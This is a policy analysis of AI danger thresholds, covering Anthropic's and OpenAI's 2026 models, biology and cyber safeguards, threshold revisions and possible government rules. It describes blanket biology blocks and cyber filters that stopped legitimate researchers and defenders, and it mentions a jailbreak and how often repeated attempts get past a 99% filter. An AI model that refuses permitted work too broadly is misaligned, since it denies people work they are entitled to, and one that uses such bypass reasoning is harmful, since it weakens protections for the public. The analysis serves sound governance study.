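Anthropic treated doubt as enough reason to trigger the lower threshold for Opus 4 but not the upper one for Mythos, possibly because it was less doubtful about Mythos. Although it did not declare that Mythos had crossed the upper threshold, it took the precaution of blocking almost all biology questions in Fable 5, the version for the general public, at launch. The company still offers two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

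OpenAI released its most recent models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in Astra's biological ability but no sudden jump.

SecureBio found a problem with the safeguards. It received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests on one biosecurity test. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request, and SecureBio finished its report four days before the release. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public might never have encountered the weakness, but a company that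 relies on several layers of protection needs to know when one of them stops working.

### What governments have decided

No government appears to have published a finding, before a model's release, that the model had crossed a danger threshold. If the NSA has designated any covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409, it has not said so publicly.

In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the discovery of a jailbreak prompted the controls. Both models returned around the start of July, with a new filter on Fable 5 that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government was therefore responding to a weakness in the safeguards, and the remedy was a better filter rather than a less capable model.

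If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That chance could be much lower if the company suspends the account after a few attempts. A government that makes a release conditional on such a filter should therefore specify how many attempts the filter must withstand and whether the company must detect them.

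### Missed dangers and false alarms

A company can make two kinds of mistake about a threshold. It can treat a dangerous model as safe, or restrict a model that would have done no serious harm. When a model is close to the threshold and the test is imprecise, reducing the chance of one mistake increases the chance of the other.

Suppose a model is dangerous if its true score is at least 50, and measured scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 5 points. One model has a true score of 52, so it is dangerous, and another has a true score of 45.

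| When the company acts | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of restricting the safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score of 50 or more | 34% | 16% |
| Measured score of 42 or more | 2% | 73% |

Moving the trigger from 50 to 42 almost eliminates the chance of missing the dangerous model, but the company would then restrict the safe model most of the time. Only a more precise test reduces both kinds of error. If the standard deviation were 2 points, a trigger of 48.5 would reduce the chance of each to about 4%.

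How cautious to be depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, M the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and F the cost of imposing them if it isn't. Safeguards are worthwhile when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If M is $5 billion and F is $50 million, safeguards are worthwhile once *p* is above about 1%. If the precaution is a long delay that costs $2 billion, *p* has to be above about 29%. This helps to explain why companies have added filters because of doubt alone, though the same doubt may not justify stopping a release.

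Missed dangers and false alarms also harm different people. A missed danger mostly harms members of the public, who may never have used the model. The developer may lose money and its reputation, but it could not compensate for an epidemic. A false alarm harms legitimate users and the developer, which loses sales.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Blocking nearly all biology requests let the company release the model for other purposes, but many biologists with harmless questions could not use it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. Vaccine researchers most need help in those same fields.

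False alarms about cyber risk can leave computers less secure. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or block legitimate defensive work, and sometimes tasks with no obvious connection to security. If a filter prevents a hospital's engineer from finding a flaw, an attacker using an open-weight model may find it first.

Companies bear only part of the harm from a danger they miss, so they have a financial reason to accept too much risk. Officials may have the opposite incentive, since voters would blame them for an attack but might never hear about a treatment delayed because researchers couldn't use a model.

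Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made the case weak. A company that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold can have good reason to restrict its own product as a precaution, but the same uncertainty is a much less persuasive reason to restrict everyone else's.

### When the company can move the threshold

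Since February 2026, Anthropic has not named in advance the tests that would decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's experience supports the case for this flexibility. Its public cyber test contained security flaws that the model had memorized, and one of its biology tests revealed part of the answer. A company bound to those tests might have had to act on a misleading score or ignore a new danger that the tests didn't cover.

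GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain commitments it won't meet. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The case against flexibility starts from the original purpose of these policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes the policies as a "forcing function". If a company has said that a capability is unsafe without certain protections, its staff have a strong reason to finish those protections in time. Anthropic says its earlier policy had this effect on its biological filters. The pressure is weaker if managers can decide after the tests which results count.

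This complaint predates the 2026 policy. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critique of an earlier revision, objected that the company had dropped predefined tests and left its employees to design and run the tests, which it described as a serious conflict of interest.

Rewording a threshold can change whether a model crosses it. A month after Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, the company judged that Mythos 5 was below the new threshold. On a literal reading, the model would probably have crossed the old one.

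The change in wording may have affected the verdict more than the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which contains the old wording, said that the company would respond to a crossing by extending its existing protections to more uses and giving policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats. Fable 5's broad block on biology provided much of that extra protection. But a government that relied on the announcement of a crossing as a warning would not have received that warning.

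A company can also weaken a threshold by changing what it commits to do once the threshold is crossed. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. In the newer policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This concern is reasonable, but under the newer policy, crossing a threshold no longer guarantees the full response that Anthropic thinks the danger calls for.

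Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The policy required outside review only if a model crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research and the company had removed important information from its public report, so a close decision about biological weapons did not by itself require it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists later changes to the rules on governance and review.

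Anthropic at least records its revisions in a public change log. Stelling and colleagues compared 12 companies' policies and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that it was often unclear who had the final say. Unless a company logs and explains its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed a threshold because the threshold was bad or just inconvenient.

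A company could keep much of the flexibility with less freedom to choose its own result. It could name a minimum set of tests in advance and let its staff add new evidence of danger at any time. If it wanted to disregard a bad result because a test had become meaningless, an outside reviewer would have to agree. Amazon's trial of CBRN attack plans, described earlier, shows that a developer can fix a decision rule before collecting data.

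### What a government could use

Governments could adopt the companies' practice of preparing safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic acted on the trend from one model to the next, which gave it time to build filters that would have been hard to add in the last week before a release. A government could require developers to prepare safeguards at an early warning level and to use them at a higher level.

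It could also allow temporary measures when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI restricted work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out Critical ability, then looked for better evidence. An official could require extra safeguards for 60 days while testers examined a model. The restriction would end unless the testers found enough evidence to renew it. Without an end date, it could last for years, because biology tests may never give a clear answer.

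A government would need stricter procedures than a company, because it would be restricting someone else's product. It would have to give reasons, treat similar models alike and let the developer appeal. It should also decide in advance how sure it needs to be before imposing each measure, and require less certainty for a filter than for a ban. Otherwise, officials could restrict one company's model on suspicion but wait for near-certainty before restricting another's.

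The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold should not profit from its release. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. A common minimum like the one Anterola and colleagues propose would also make it harder for companies to compete by adopting weaker thresholds.

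Governments will also have to revise their thresholds as tests become too easy and evidence improves. When officials change a threshold, they could assess the next model under both the old and new versions and publish both results. If the model crossed only the old threshold, they would have to explain why the change was justified.
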